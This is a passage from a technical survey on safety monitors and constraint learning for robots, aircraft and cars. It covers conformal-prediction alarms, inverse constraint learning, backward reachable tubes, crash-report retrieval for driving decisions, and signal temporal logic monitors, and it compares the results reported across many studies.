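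That algorithm is contrived, and the nearest-example score seems to behave better. In the quadcopter work, Feldman and colleagues drew 1,000 artificial data sets of 30 unsafe points each. The share of new unsafe points that the method caught varied between data sets but generally stayed close to the target, and it got closer when each data set had 60 or 120 points. This is encouraging, but it doesn't guarantee that the share will be close to the target for any particular data set.

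In the flight-test simulation, only the aircraft's parameters are random, so the manoeuvre plays out the same way every time once they are fixed. The 10% miss rate therefore refers to one in ten of the aircraft that would exceed the limit, not one in ten flights of the same aircraft. A pilot who repeats the manoeuvre on a prototype that the monitor misses would get no timely warning on any attempt. In a real test, wind and sensor noise would add some variation, but the flights would still share one set of parameters.

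The monitor also shows the pilot a number between 0 and 1, called a p-value, and raises the alarm when the p-value is at or above the chosen miss rate. If 20 of the 50 stored scores are at or above the current one, the p-value is 21/51, or 0.41. The p-value measures how typical the current prediction would be of an unsafe run. A value of 0.41 does not mean a 41% chance of exceeding 0.5 g, because that chance also depends on how common unsafe runs are and how often normal runs look similar.

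### The test against simpler scores

Feldman and colleagues trained the monitor on 10 different data sets, each with 50 unsafe runs, and tested it on 500 simulated runs. They compared it with four simpler versions, all calibrated in the same way:

- one that applied the nearest-example score directly to the 18 recent readings, without predicting anything
- one that compressed the 18 readings to six numbers by principal component analysis, which keeps as much of their variation as possible
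- one that used only the current lateral acceleration as its score
- one that used only the predicted lateral acceleration

The full method's average miss rate stayed below the chosen level throughout. The version based on predicted acceleration slightly exceeded it in places, which the researchers attribute to averaging over only 10 data sets.

The full method let more normal runs pass without an alarm than three of the alternatives did, but fewer than the predicted lateral acceleration did. That alternative is based on the known limit, so it leaves out the five other quantities that the general score has to include. It is also easier to understand. With 50 unsafe runs and a 10% miss rate, the alarm threshold is the fifth-lowest acceleration predicted for those runs, and an engineer could print it on the pilot's test card.

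When people can write down the limit, they should probably build the score from it and use the data only to predict and calibrate. The nearest-example score is meant for limits that have no convenient formula, such as those that depend on a slow structural analysis or a pilot's judgement. The flight-test study didn't include such a case, but the quadcopter work did. One of the researchers watched 200 simulated flights towards a gate and stopped the 45 that seemed likely to miss it. The monitor learned from the camera images, and its average miss rate on other flights stayed within the chosen level.

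### A bound that holds for most data sets

A probably approximately correct (PAC) bound holds for almost every data set rather than on average. Shalev-Shwartz proves the simplest version in *Introduction to Machine Learning (67577) Lecture 2*. The hypothesis space has a finite number of rules, |H|, and one of them is right about every case. The learner sees *m* independent examples and returns any rule that fits them all.

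A rule that is wrong in more than a share ε of cases has a chance below (1 − ε)ᵐ of fitting all *m* examples. There are at most |H| such rules, so the chance that any of them fits is below |H|(1 − ε)ᵐ, which is at most |H|e^(−εm). To keep this chance to δ or less, it is enough to have

m ≥ ln(|H|/δ) / ε

If there are 1,000 possible rules and the user wants an error of at most 10% with 95% confidence, *m* must be at least ln(20,000)/0.1, which rounds up to 100 examples. Conformal prediction can guarantee an average miss rate of 10% with only nine unsafe runs.

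The PAC bound needs more data but gives a stronger guarantee, since at most one data set in 20 would produce a rule whose error exceeds the bound. It also requires the hypothesis space to contain a correct rule. For example, it would not apply directly to the runway rules in *World2Rules*, because the software discarded examples until some set of rules fitted the rest. Conformal prediction works even if no score separates the cases perfectly.

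The error in the bound also combines misses and false alarms, so a rule that never raises an alarm can meet the target if unsafe examples are rare. Limiting the miss rate to 10% would require all 100 examples to be unsafe, and the bound would then not limit false alarms. *ProbGuard* (2025), which the section on AI agents covers, includes a PAC analysis of estimated risks.

### When the aircraft differs from the simulator

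Both kinds of guarantee require future cases to come from the same distribution as the examples. The flight-test simulator uses linear equations with constant parameters, but a real aircraft near its limits may not respond in proportion to the controls.

*Conformal Prediction for Early Stopping in Mixed Integer Optimization* (2026) proves that the failure rate rises by at most ρ if the real distribution is within a total variation distance ρ of the calibration distribution. This distance is the largest difference between the probabilities that the two distributions give to the same event. With ρ = 0.1, a guaranteed maximum miss rate of 10% becomes 20%. However, nobody can measure ρ for an aircraft that hasn't yet flown the manoeuvre.

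The miss-rate guarantee only requires the simulated unsafe runs to match the real ones. It still holds if the aircraft exceeds the limit twice as often as the simulator predicts, provided the violations look the same beforehand. Feldman and colleagues tested a related case with a simulated quadcopter that could hit pillars on either side of a room. They set a target miss rate of 5% and used 25 collisions as the unsafe examples. When the examples included collisions on both sides, even in a ratio of one to three, the miss rate stayed near 5% for every mix of collisions in the test. When all the examples came from one side, the miss rate rose sharply as collisions on the other side became more common. This suggests simulating a wide range of parameters for flight tests, including unlikely ones, because a kind of failure that is rare in the examples raises the miss rate much less than one that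 is missing.

The alarm can change the distribution. *Distributed Interactive Conformal Prediction for Multi-Agent Systems* (2026) describes this problem for groups of agents, where new safety margins change how the agents behave and may invalidate the guarantee behind those margins. In the quadcopter experiments, the original controller crashed in 52% of runs. When the researchers made it avoid every state that would set off the alarm, it still crashed in 32% of runs, because the collisions moved to corners of the pillars that the examples hadn't covered. Another version, which flew normally until its planned path triggered an alarm and then steered towards a recorded safe flight, crashed in 14% of runs.

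The case of a test pilot who flies the planned manoeuvre and aborts at the alarm is similar to the last version, because the flight doesn't change until the alarm sounds. If pilots learn to keep the displayed number low, any remaining violations may differ from the stored ones, and the engineers would have to calibrate again.

The same researchers also made 30 real quadcopter flights with a controller calibrated in a simulator. The p-value stayed below the alarm threshold in simulation and mostly stayed below it in the real flights, but sometimes rose above it. They attribute this to differences between simulation and real flight, such as errors in estimating the quadcopter's position and speed. The real flights tested the controller's behaviour and were too few to measure a miss rate.

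### Three monitors for a camera that finds the runway

A calibrated alarm needs some way of detecting that conditions no longer match its data. Dario, Chenevier and colleagues (2026), in *Unifying Runtime Monitoring Approaches for Safety-Critical Machine Learning*, tested several for a neural network that locates the runway in images taken during landing. They distinguish three classes of threat:

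- **Operation outside the intended conditions.** Designers specify where and how the system may operate. In a flight test, a pilot flying a different manoeuvre would be such a violation.
- **Unfamiliar data within those conditions.** The training data don't cover everything the designers allowed. An aircraft with parameters outside the simulated range would be an example.
- **Errors on familiar data.** The system fails although the case resembles its training data. The 10% miss rate in the flight-test study covers only failures of this kind.

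They built one monitor for each class. The first compares the aircraft's position and attitude with limits written by people, such as a distance of 0.08 to 3 nautical miles and a roll of at most 10 degrees. The image monitor measures brightness, saturation, entropy (roughly, how varied the pixels are) and the amount of edges, and rejects an image if any of the four is extreme compared with the training images. The network monitor takes numbers from the last layer before the network's output and groups those from correct detections. It draws a box around each group and rejects a detection whose numbers fall outside every box.

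The researchers trained the network on 6,410 synthetic images of 22 runways and tested it on 2,212 images of 79 others. They kept each runway's images in the same set because pictures of the same runway are too similar to count as independent. A result counted as wrong if the network missed the runway, reported a false one or drew a box that overlapped the true one by less than 70%. The network was wrong on 20.2% of the images by this strict standard. The table restates the published results as recall, false alarm rate and precision, where an unsafe case is an image the network gets wrong.

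| Monitor | Recall | False alarm rate | Precision |
|---|---|---|---|
| Position and attitude | 23% | 20% | 22% |
| Image properties | 20% | 19% | 21% |
| Inside the network | 20% | 8% | 38% |
| All three | 48% | 39% | 24% |

Together, the monitors reduced the share of images with an undetected error from 20.2% to 10.5%, but they also rejected images that the network had read correctly, amounting to 31.1% of all images. Dario and colleagues see the results as evidence that the monitors complement each other, but consider the loss of availability too great for safety-critical use.

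The combination does less well on precision. A monitor that rejected images at random would have a precision of 20.2%, and the first two monitors barely exceed that, partly because they are meant to reject unsuitable conditions whether or not the network can cope. Random rejection would therefore also have caught most of the errors they caught on these images.

The researchers then corrupted the test images to imitate bad weather and camera faults.

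| Images | Network wrong | Image monitor: recall / false alarms | Network monitor: recall / false alarms |
|---|---|---|---|
| Original | 20% | 20% / 19% | 20% / 8% |
| Medium fog | 26% | 76% / 79% | 22% / 12% |
| Medium frosted blur | 39% | 16% / 22% | 16% / 18% |
| Severe noise | 82% | 100% / 100% | 6% / 46% |

With severe noise, the image monitor rejected every image, which is reasonable when the network is wrong four times out of five. In medium fog it rejected nearly four images in five, although the network still read about three quarters of them correctly. Frosted blur is more worrying because the errors almost doubled while the monitor still rejected about 19% of the images, the same share as before the corruption. The blur evidently left the four properties within their usual ranges.

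The network monitor did worst on severe noise, where it rejected correct results more often than wrong ones. This is probably because it checks only the runways that the network detects. If noise hides the runway completely, the monitor has no detection to check and raises no alarm.

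## Obstacle constraints inferred from safe demonstrations

Inverse constraint learning needs only safe demonstrations by someone pursuing a known goal, whereas Feldman and colleagues' quadcopter monitor needed recorded collisions. If the demonstrator avoided a better way of reaching the goal, the learner infers that it must be forbidden, as with the hurried crew in the opening section. *Learning Shared Safety Constraints from Multi-task Demonstrations* (Kim, Swamy and colleagues, 2023) gives the example of people who make toast or wash up without breaking the plates. A kitchen robot should learn from them to keep the plates whole during any chore.

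Knowing a driver's goal eases the difficulty behind Gold's theorem. If a competent driver never takes a shortcut to that goal, that is evidence against a rule that permits everything.

Engineers usually write the goal as a reward function, which scores every moment of a run. In *Inverse Constrained Reinforcement Learning* (2020), people supply the reward, and the method uses demonstrations only to learn what the robot must not do. *Learning Safety Constraints from Demonstrations with Unknown Rewards* (2023) does not require a known reward. Kim and colleagues object that this method treats all unseen behaviour as unsafe and restricts the robot to mixtures of what the demonstrators did, so the robot may do badly on a new task.

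### Finding the shortcut, then forbidding it

A policy is a rule for choosing an action in every situation. The learner can start with a constraint that permits everything, and it then alternates between two steps:

1. Find the policy that earns the most reward without breaking the current constraint, usually by trial and error in a simulator.
2. Choose a new constraint that penalises the policies found so far as heavily as possible, compared with the demonstrator.

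J(π, r) is the total reward that policy π collects in a run, and J(π, c) is its total penalty under constraint *c*. The first step maximises J(π, r) while keeping J(π, c) below a small tolerance. The second step picks the *c* that maximises the average of J(π, c) − J(π_E, c), where π_E is the demonstrator's policy.

Suppose a robot has to cross a room, and the demonstrator always walks round a rug in the middle. With no constraint yet, the robot's best path goes straight over the rug. The second step penalises the centre of the rug, because the robot went there and the demonstrator didn't. The robot's next path crosses the rug nearer the edge, and the learner penalises that area too. The process settles when the robot can't find a better path than the demonstrator's without entering a penalised area.

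Many implementations also make the policy partly random so that it explores. The robot then wanders throughout the room, which pushes the learner to penalise every place the demonstrator did not visit, including bare floor. Kim and colleagues address this by learning one constraint from several tasks that share it, since demonstrators with different destinations cover more of the floor.

One experiment used a simulated maze with ten tasks, each a different combination of start and goal. A constraint learned from one task included walls that didn't exist and would have blocked more than half of the tasks. Learning ten constraints separately and averaging them didn't help. A single constraint learned from all ten tasks together roughly matched the real walls.

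Kim and colleagues prove that, for a single task and with enough rounds, a robot that plans under one of the learned constraints earns at least as much reward as the demonstrator and is almost as safe. They don't make the stronger promise of recovering the true constraint. Their conditions for doing so require as many distinct, optimal demonstrators as there are combinations of state and action, or 400 for a robot with four possible moves on a 10-by-10 grid.

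### States from which failure is inevitable

Qadri, Swamy and colleagues (2025), in *Your Learned Constraint is Secretly a Backward Reachable Tube*, investigated what such a constraint describes when the learning goes well. Their example is a car driving through a forest. The failure set contains the states in which failure has already happened, which here means that the car is touching a tree. The backward reachable tube contains every state from which the car can no longer avoid the failure set. A car one metre from a trunk and heading for it at 100 km/h is in the tube but not yet in the failure set. The failure set depends only on where the trees are, while the tube also depends on the car's brakes and steering.

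Safe demonstrations can't show whether a driver is avoiding only the trees or the whole tube. Suppose two drivers have the same car and the same goal, but one avoids the trees and the other avoids the tube. Any route that avoids the tube also avoids the trees, because the tube contains them. Any route that avoids the trees must also avoid the tube, because a driver who entered it would end up hitting a tree. Both drivers therefore have the same routes to choose from and the same best ones. To tell the drivers apart from safe driving alone, an algorithm would have to assume something about the form of the constraint. A crash would help because it shows where the failure occurred. The next section covers learning from crashes.

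Under ideal conditions, the two-step method returns the tube. In the first step, with no constraint and some randomness, the learner's policy visits every state. In the second, the ideal penalty for a state is

log(how often the learner visits it / how often the demonstrator visits it)

The demonstrator never enters the tube, so the denominator there is zero and the penalty is infinite. If the demonstrator visits every state outside the tube at least occasionally, the penalty at those states is finite, so the forbidden states are exactly those in the tube.

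This proof relies heavily on the assumption that demonstrators visit every safe state. Real drivers don't, and any safe state they all miss ends up in the forbidden set along with the tube. Qadri and colleagues point out that pooling many tasks makes the assumption easier to meet. The proof also requires that the demonstrator be optimal for the known reward, apart from a set amount of randomness, and that the learner have a perfect solver.

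Formally, a state is in the tube if the worst possible disturbance, such as wind that always blows towards the nearest tree, could force a failure from there. A demonstrator driving in ordinary wind can pass through some of these states unharmed, so the equivalence holds only if the demonstrator plans for the worst wind too.

Learned constraints can mark safe areas as unsafe when few demonstrations pass through them. In *Learning Neural Control Barrier Functions from Expert Demonstrations using Inverse Constraint Learning*, Yang and Sibai (2025) used learned constraints to label simulated states as safe or unsafe, then trained safety filters on the labels. A safety filter is a program that corrects a controller's commands when they would lead to danger. In one test, a robot had to get past a round obstacle, and the 150 demonstrations clustered near it. The learned constraint covered the obstacle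 correctly but also marked the open space further away as unsafe. They warn that the same over-caution can occur if the demonstrator departs from the assumed controller for reasons other than safety.

Their filters also sometimes failed to prevent collisions. A simulated car collided in 1.8% of runs, compared with 0.3% when the filter was trained on the true labels. For a quadrotor that had to stay off the ground, the collision rates with 60 demonstrations were 17.1% and 1.5%. Part of that gap came from a shortcut that sped up training, and without it the quadrotor's collision rate fell to 9.3%.

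### An agile car and a less agile one

Qadri and colleagues tested their theory on two simulated cars that had to drive round a circular obstacle of radius 1. Both cars move forward at a base speed of 0.6, and a disturbance can push them by up to 0.6 along each axis of the map. The agile car can change its speed by up to 1.5 in either direction and turn at a rate of up to 1.5. For the less agile car, both limits are 0.7.

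Suppose each car faces the obstacle with the strongest push from behind and goes into full reverse. The agile car's speed towards the obstacle is 0.6 − 1.5 + 0.6 = −0.3, so it backs away. The less agile car's speed is 0.6 − 0.7 + 0.6 = +0.5, so it keeps approaching and has to turn aside in time. Its tube therefore reaches well beyond the obstacle, while the agile car's tube is only slightly larger than the obstacle.

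The researchers trained simulated drivers with access to the obstacle's location and collected about 200 demonstrations with varied starts and goals. They gave Kim and colleagues' method the demonstrations but not the obstacle's location. Separately, they computed the true tubes on a grid of eight million combinations of position and heading.

On the maps, the learned constraints resemble the true tubes, and the forbidden region is larger for the less agile car. Qadri and colleagues attribute the errors to limited coverage, since each extra task requires training another driver. They also report classification scores averaged over three training runs, but according to the caption these compare the constraints with the failure set, so they are poor evidence that the constraints match the tubes. The evidence for the theory is therefore mostly the maps, which cover one obstacle and two cars.

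The experiment also suggests why earlier researchers could mistake the learned constraint for the obstacle itself. They often tested agile robots, for which the two are nearly the same.

### The same wall with different brakes

A car travelling at speed *v* that brakes at a constant rate *a* needs a distance of v²/(2a) to stop. At 20 m/s (72 km/h), braking at 8 m/s² takes 400/16 = 25 metres, and braking at 4 m/s² takes 50 metres. The two rates could be for different cars, or for one car on dry and slippery roads. If the road ends at a wall and there is no room to steer, the failure set is the same in both cases, but at 20 m/s the tube covers the last 25 metres at the higher braking rate and the last 50 metres at the lower one.

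Assume that a learner has recovered each tube exactly. Using either constraint on the other car has these effects at 20 m/s:

| Constraint learned from | Used on | Planner that simulates the car's own brakes | Monitor that checks only the current state |
|---|---|---|---|
| weaker brakes | stronger brakes | slows down sooner than necessary | alarm at 50 m, where 25 m would do |
| stronger brakes | weaker brakes | starts braking at 50 m, as it should | alarm at 25 m, when the car needs 50 m |

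A constraint learned from the weaker brakes is too cautious for the stronger ones. At 40 metres from the wall, it limits the car to 17.9 m/s, although a car with the stronger brakes could stop from 25.3 m/s, and from 20 m/s it would stop with 15 metres to spare. Qadri and colleagues reach the same conclusion for any transfer from a less agile system to a more agile one.

In the other direction, the constraint requires a distance of at least v²/16. A planner for the weaker car simulates its brakes, which shows that if the car starts braking closer than 50 metres from the wall, it will break the constraint before it stops. If it starts braking at 50 metres, it is still 12.5 metres away when it has slowed to 10 m/s, and the constraint requires only 6.25 metres. The plan is therefore as good as one made with the weaker car's own tube.

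Qadri and colleagues say this about constraints learned from a perfectly agile system, whose tube equals the failure set. They conclude that a constraint from a moderately agile system would make a less agile robot overcautious. The braking example contradicts that conclusion, and so does their own assumption that the less agile robot's tube contains the moderately agile system's tube. A robot outside its own tube has, by definition, a way to stay outside it, and therefore outside any smaller tube within it. An exact constraint from a more agile system therefore does not make a less agile robot overcautious.

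A monitor that only compares the current state with the constraint has no such protection. This point goes beyond Qadri and colleagues' analysis, which covers only planning. With the constraint from the stronger brakes, the alarm sounds 25 metres from the wall. If the driver of the weaker car brakes fully and immediately, the car still hits the wall at √(400 − 2 × 4 × 25) ≈ 14.1 m/s, about 51 km/h. The car would travel another 20 metres for each second the driver took to react. Calibrating the alarm on collisions of the stronger car wouldn't fix this, because the guarantee holds only for runs from the same distribution as the calibration runs.

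A learned constraint that is safe in a planner can therefore be dangerous in a monitor. To reuse it there, engineers would have to add a model of the new car's brakes and compute a new tube.

### Separating the obstacle from the brakes

Qadri and colleagues suggest, among other things, learning the constraint from features that don't depend on the dynamics. If the hypothesis space contains only rules of the form "stay at least *c* metres from the wall", the learner can't make the rule depend on speed. Demonstrations in which cars stop close to the wall move *c* towards zero, so the learned constraint reflects the wall's position rather than the cars' braking ability. Each car can then use this constraint to work out its own braking distance.

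There is some evidence that restricting the constraint in this way works. When Kim and colleagues let it depend only on the velocity of a simulated walking robot, the learner found the true speed limit of 0.75. In *Learning Unknown Constraints without Unsafe Data via Optimality and Counterfactual Regularization*, Zhang, Chou and Chiu (2026) specified that the constraint was a minimum position and gave the learner one demonstration per robot. The true minimum was −3.0 for two of the robots. The learner returned −2.98 for one and −2.05 for the other, whose demonstration fitted the optimality assumption less well.

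The drawback is that someone must already know which features matter. A constraint on position alone can't express a danger that depends on speed, such as landing too fast. For the cars, engineers could use the share of available braking needed to stop before the wall, v²/(2ad), where *a* is the available deceleration and *d* is the distance left. This equals 1 at the edge of the tube for every car. But engineers must already know how the safe limit varies between vehicles, as they must when expressing landing speeds relative to VREF.

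Qadri and colleagues also propose, but haven't tested, collecting demonstrations from several systems, learning a constraint for each and forbidding only the states that all the constraints forbid. For the two cars at 20 m/s, this would forbid the last 25 metres, which is the tube of the car with stronger brakes, rather than just the wall. If one system is more agile in every respect, adding the others doesn't shrink the forbidden region. The approach would help more with systems that have different strengths, such as one car that brakes hard and another that turns sharply. It is also sensitive to errors, because a dangerous state is permitted if even one learned constraint wrongly permits it.

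Work on learning rewards offers a more efficient way to choose the systems. Earlier theory showed that demonstrations under two sufficiently different sets of dynamics can be enough to recover a reward that works under others. The learner in *Inferring Transferable Rewards via Active Inverse Reinforcement Learning* (Villin, Freihaut and colleagues, 2026) first tries each available set of dynamics, then collects demonstrations under whichever set would reveal most about the parts of the reward still uncertain. It needed up to five times fewer demonstrations than the alternatives to learn an equally transferable reward. A car maker could similarly vary the braking limit on a test car and choose the most informative settings. But the theory covers only rewards of limited size, so it doesn't directly apply to an absolute prohibition, which acts like an infinite penalty.

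Jang, Song and Park (2023), in *Inverse Constraint Learning and Generalization by Transferable Reward Decomposition*, separate the constraint from the task without assuming that the reward is known. Their method first infers one overall reward that explains the demonstrations. It then attributes as much of that reward as possible to the task, using only features that people have marked as relevant, such as the distance to the goal, and treats the rest as the constraint.

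In the researchers' main test, a simulated robot had to carry an object on a tray without letting it tilt more than 15 degrees. The method learned from 32 demonstrations with a bar-shaped object, and the researchers then tested it in 6,000 settings with three kinds of object, two of them new. It had the highest success rate of the six methods compared, up to 89.1%. A real robot arm that had learned from 16 demonstrations with a bar also carried a T-shaped object successfully.

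New objects balance differently, so this is evidence that the constraint transfers between dynamics. However, the robot learned a new policy for each situation under the old constraint, which is the planning case, so the result doesn't show that the constraint would work as an alarm. Removing the task from the reward also doesn't remove the dynamics. The learner's inputs include how fast the tray is moving and turning, so what remains can still cover states in which the object hasn't yet tilted too far but inevitably will.

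A constraint in the form of a penalty can also fail when the rewards change, whereas a prohibition would still hold. *Understanding Constraint Inference in Safety-Critical Inverse Reinforcement Learning* (Yue, Wang and colleagues, 2025) illustrates this with two routes. Suppose an unsafe route earns 2 points and a safe one earns 1. A penalty of 1.5 reduces the unsafe route's total to 0.5, which explains why the demonstrator took the safe one. If the unsafe route earns 2.5 and the safe one 0.5 in a new environment, the unsafe route still has the higher total after the penalty, with 1 point against 0.5.

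In Yue and colleagues' four simulated grids, the new environments had larger rewards and twice as much random movement. The learned penalties led to unsafe policies there. The explicit constraints kept the robot safe but took more data to learn. Jang and colleagues' method avoids the problem in principle by adjusting the penalty's weight for each new task so that the cost does not exceed the highest level in the demonstrations.

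Yue and colleagues' safety guarantee covers only what is forbidden in both environments. If a constraint is learned from a car with stronger brakes and used on one with weaker brakes, the guarantee covers the last 25 metres but not the stretch between 25 and 50 metres, where the car with weaker brakes is already bound to crash.

For constraints of unknown form, Zhang and colleagues generate the missing unsafe examples. Their software learns from the demonstrations how the robot moves, makes small random changes to the demonstrated actions and keeps the variants that seem to earn more reward. They prove that, in the ideal case, such a variant must break the constraint itself within the simulated stretch. A variant that only makes a later failure unavoidable doesn't count as an improvement, because it has no safe continuation. The variants kept would therefore be evidence about the failure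 set instead of the tube. In practice, the software only estimates what happens after the stretch, and it penalises the average over the whole stretch, including the approach to the obstacle.

In four simulated mazes, the regions the method learned overlapped the true obstacles by 71% on average, against 43% for the main alternative, which also had access to runs that might be unsafe. The researchers measured the overlap for a robot at rest, which can stay where it is if it is outside an obstacle. The tube and the failure set are therefore the same at zero speed, so the scores don't show which of them the method learned.

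## Crash reports and simulated violations in road driving

A crash shows where the failure lies, which safe demonstrations can't, but ordinary driving records contain very few crashes. According to Waymo, which runs driverless taxis in several US cities, human drivers in the same areas have 3.91 injury crashes per million miles, or one every 256,000 miles. Waymo's cars had 0.71 per million over 220.6 million miles up to March 2026, or about 157 crashes. In *The Case for Negative Data*, Patrikar, Sharma and colleagues (2025) note that the public data sets nuScenes, nuPlan and the Waymo Open Motion Dataset contain only safe driving.

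Liu and Feng (2022) show in *"Curse of rarity" for autonomous vehicles* that collecting more miles is an inefficient remedy. A neural network learns by computing a change to its parameters from each example and averaging these changes over many examples. In Liu and Feng's model, the changes from ordinary moments cancel out on average, so they add noise but no information about safety. If one moment in a million is critical, then under a simplifying assumption the variance of the average is at least a million times what it would be with the changes from ordinary moments set to zero.

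Liu and Feng add that a learner needs near misses as well as crashes, to see how drivers avoid a collision. Near misses are more common than crashes. *Simulating the Unseen* (2025) reports that SHRP2, a large study of everyday driving, recorded hundreds of crashes and thousands of near-crashes.

Patrikar and colleagues get their unsafe examples from written reports of real crashes. *Mining Specifications for Predictive Safety Monitoring* (Nesterini, Bartocci and colleagues, 2025) generates its unsafe examples in a simulator.

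### Crash reports as precedents

Patrikar and colleagues used about 1,400 crash narratives collected by the US National Highway Traffic Safety Administration (NHTSA). A narrative might describe how V1 was travelling eastbound when V2 turned across its path. These labels and compass directions don't appear in footage from a car's camera, so a language model rewrites the story from one driver's viewpoint, with phrases such as "the car in front". It then splits the story into the road, the driver's own car and its action, the other road users and their actions, and whether there was a collision. For normal examples, software writes captions for nuScenes videos, and a language model splits the captions in much the same way.

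To judge a proposed action, such as "merge left", the software describes the current scene in this format and inserts the action. It turns the text of each part into a vector and compares it with the stored records:

similarity = Σ wₜ × (closest match between parts of type *t*)

The weights wₜ add up to 1. In a made-up example with equal weights, a crash report scores 0.9 for how well it matches the road, 0.9 for the traffic and only 0.3 for the driver's own car. Its similarity is 0.7, the same as a report that scores 0.7 on all three. A report can therefore rank highly even though its driver did something quite different.

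The system sends GPT-4o the closest records, each marked as a crash or ordinary driving, and asks for one of three labels. "Unsafe" means that the action would probably lead to a collision, a broken rule or a hazardous interaction. "Safe" means legal and physically safe, but not what a reasonable driver would choose, such as stopping on a clear road. "Reasonable" means safe and likely to be chosen. The third label matters because a monitor that allowed only stopping would be safe but have no practical use.

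People labelled 1,275 scene-action pairs, 425 for each of three labels. The table gives GPT-4o's recall for two of the labels, which is the share of pairs with each label that it labelled correctly.

| Precedents given to the model | Recall on unsafe actions | Recall on reasonable actions |
|---|---|---|
| None | 72% | 24% |
| Ordinary driving only | 68% | 27% |
| Ordinary driving and crash reports | 50% | 53% |

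Without precedents, GPT-4o recognised fewer than a third of the reasonable actions, which is worse than choosing at random among the three labels, and it labelled 37% of them unsafe. Adding precedents from ordinary driving barely helped. Adding crash reports as well roughly doubled recall on reasonable actions, but the model then missed half of the unsafe actions, about 213 instead of 119.

Reading about crashes made the model less cautious. Patrikar and colleagues argue that real crashes show where the limit lies, so the model no longer treats every assertive manoeuvre as dangerous. The results only partly support this explanation. With crash reports, GPT-4o labelled 53% of the reasonable actions as reasonable, but it also gave that label to 36% of the unsafe ones, so some of the improvement came from approving more actions of every kind.

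### When no crash report matches

Patrikar and colleagues noticed that when the model classified an unsafe action as safe, the retrieved crash reports often didn't resemble the scene. They think the model treated the lack of a matching crash as weak evidence of safety. This is plausible, but they don't test it by reporting recall separately for scenes with close matches and scenes with distant ones.

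With so few reports, the lack of a match means little. If a certain kind of crash makes up one in 2,000 crashes, there is a 50% chance that a random sample of 1,400 reports contains none. The search also returns a fixed number of records, however poorly they match, so the model has to determine when none of them is relevant.

The researchers propose two remedies but tested neither. The first is a larger and more varied collection of reports, since their budget didn't cover all of NHTSA's. With 14,000 reports, the chance of missing that kind of crash would fall to about 0.1%, but the chance of missing a kind that makes up one in 200,000 crashes would still be 93%.

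The second is to prompt the model to reason about how the action could go wrong, whenever no precedent is similar enough. That requires a cutoff for "similar enough". Xing, Zheng and colleagues (2026) use one in *DriveVLA-M0*, a driving planner that retrieves its own past failures and adjusts itself to them before choosing a path. If no stored failure passes the cutoff, the planner keeps its original path. The equivalent for Patrikar and colleagues would be to let GPT-4o judge such scenes without precedents. It caught 72% of the unsafe actions that way.

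### Counterfactuals and newer models

A second version of the system also evaluates alternatives. If the proposed action is to nudge left, the model might propose stopping briefly instead, retrieve precedents for that and judge it. It can repeat this several times before labelling the original action. The share of unsafe actions labelled reasonable fell from 36% to 24%, while recall on reasonable actions stayed at 53%. Recall on safe actions rose from 58% to 66%.

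Oh and Lee (2026), in *Teaching VLMs What to Say, Not How to Reason*, give a reason to be careful about such gains. They trained five small vision-language models on accident videos, with and without a counterfactual reasoning step before the decision. The step generally moved the models towards stopping or slowing down. With it, Qwen2.5-VL-3B recognised 76% of accidents, up from 61%, but correctly identified only 33% of accident-free clips, down from 49%. Hiding the object that caused an accident changed the models' decisions about as often as hiding an irrelevant one.

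Those models had become more cautious without getting better at finding the cause of the danger. Caution alone doesn't explain Patrikar and colleagues' result, because it would have lowered recall on reasonable actions. Their model was also much larger and had precedents for each alternative.

GPT-4o is well behind current models. *Same Clip, Different Moment* (Vasileva, 2026) tested six newer models as hazard monitors on 925 real clips, mostly from dashcams. Each model received five seconds of video at a time and decided whether to warn. Three people judged the same frames for some of the clips. One second before the annotated start of the hazard, people warned on 25% of the hazard clips and Claude Opus 5.5 on 57%. Half a second before the accident, people warned on 84%, GPT-6 Astra on 69% and Nemotron-3.5-Super-VL on 19%.

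Vasileva also used a video editor to erase the road user who had caused the danger. In the 81 checked clips where this worked, GPT-6 Astra's warning rate just before impact was 76.5 percentage points lower than when the editor only changed the road user's colour, so its warnings evidently depended on the hazard itself. Claude Opus 5.5 still warned on 25 of the 81 clips, and a person who watched the same clips agreed with only 3 of those warnings.

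None of the six models had crash reports. They judge scenes better than the small models in Oh and Lee's study, but they might still treat the lack of a precedent as a sign that a scene is safe.

### Learning from violations in a simulator

Nesterini and colleagues start from a human-written safety rule, such as a minimum distance to the nearest obstacle. The car can't check this rule directly because its sensors don't give the true distance. A simulator provides that distance, so the researchers use it to label each simulated run as normal or unsafe. They then learn an STL formula that predicts the label from the sensor readings the car would have. To make the formula give early warning, they remove the last 100 simulation steps from each recording before learning.

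They tested this on two tasks:

- **Following a car.** A car steers by camera behind a black lead car, and the true distance *d* must always satisfy 5 < *d* < 15. A dark box beside the road can mislead the camera, so that the car steers into the box. About 15% of runs were unsafe.
- **Avoiding traffic cones.** A car has to recognise three cones in front of a broken-down vehicle and change lanes before touching them. About 5% of runs were unsafe.

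The user first supplies a grammar, which defines the hypothesis space by listing the operators and measurements that a formula may combine. Engineers can leave out measurements that would make the result hard to interpret. Here the grammar allowed every STL operator except "until", with at most seven operators and predicates in a formula.

The search starts with a random formula with blanks for the numbers, and an optimiser fills them in. The program then replaces a random part of the formula with another that the grammar allows, and fits the numbers again. It uses simulated annealing to decide whether to keep each change, whereas Kong and colleagues used simulated annealing only to choose the numbers in their ship formulas. After at most 50 changes, the program returns the best formula it has found.

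Because violations are rare, the formula "true" is wrong on only 5% of the cone runs. Nesterini and colleagues therefore calculate a cost separately for the normal and the unsafe runs, and add the two:

cost for one group = share misclassified + ½ × average size of the wrong margins + 2 if the share exceeds 70%

The margins are the robustness values of the misclassified runs, on a scale with a maximum of 1. The formula "true" misclassifies every unsafe run, so its cost is at least 1 + 2 = 3. A formula that misclassifies 20% of each group has a much higher error rate than "true", but its cost is at most 0.2 + 0.2 + 0.5 + 0.5 = 1.4, so the search ranks it above "true".

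The random search returns different formulas each time, so the researchers learn ten, each from a different set of 200 runs, and combine them. In their best method, the monitor adds up the ten robustness values and raises an alarm unless the total is positive, so a clear violation of one formula can outweigh narrow satisfaction of others. For example, if three formulas had values of +0.05, +0.02 and −0.40, a majority vote would classify the run as normal, but the total of −0.33 would raise an alarm.

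The researchers trained on 2,000 runs per task, tested on 400 others and averaged the results over ten repetitions.

| Monitor | Following: accuracy | Following: recall | Cones: accuracy | Cones: recall |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Nesterini and colleagues, total robustness | 95% | 77% | 93% | 96% |
| Bombara and colleagues' STL tree | 83% | 0% | 94% | 0% |
| Majority vote of ordinary decision trees | 83% | 0% | 94% | 4% |

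Bombara and colleagues' method, which had separated the simulated ships almost perfectly, returned "true" for both tasks. It detected no violations in the cone task, yet its accuracy there was higher than the new monitor's. The new monitor's precision was 95% for the following task and 81% for the cone task.

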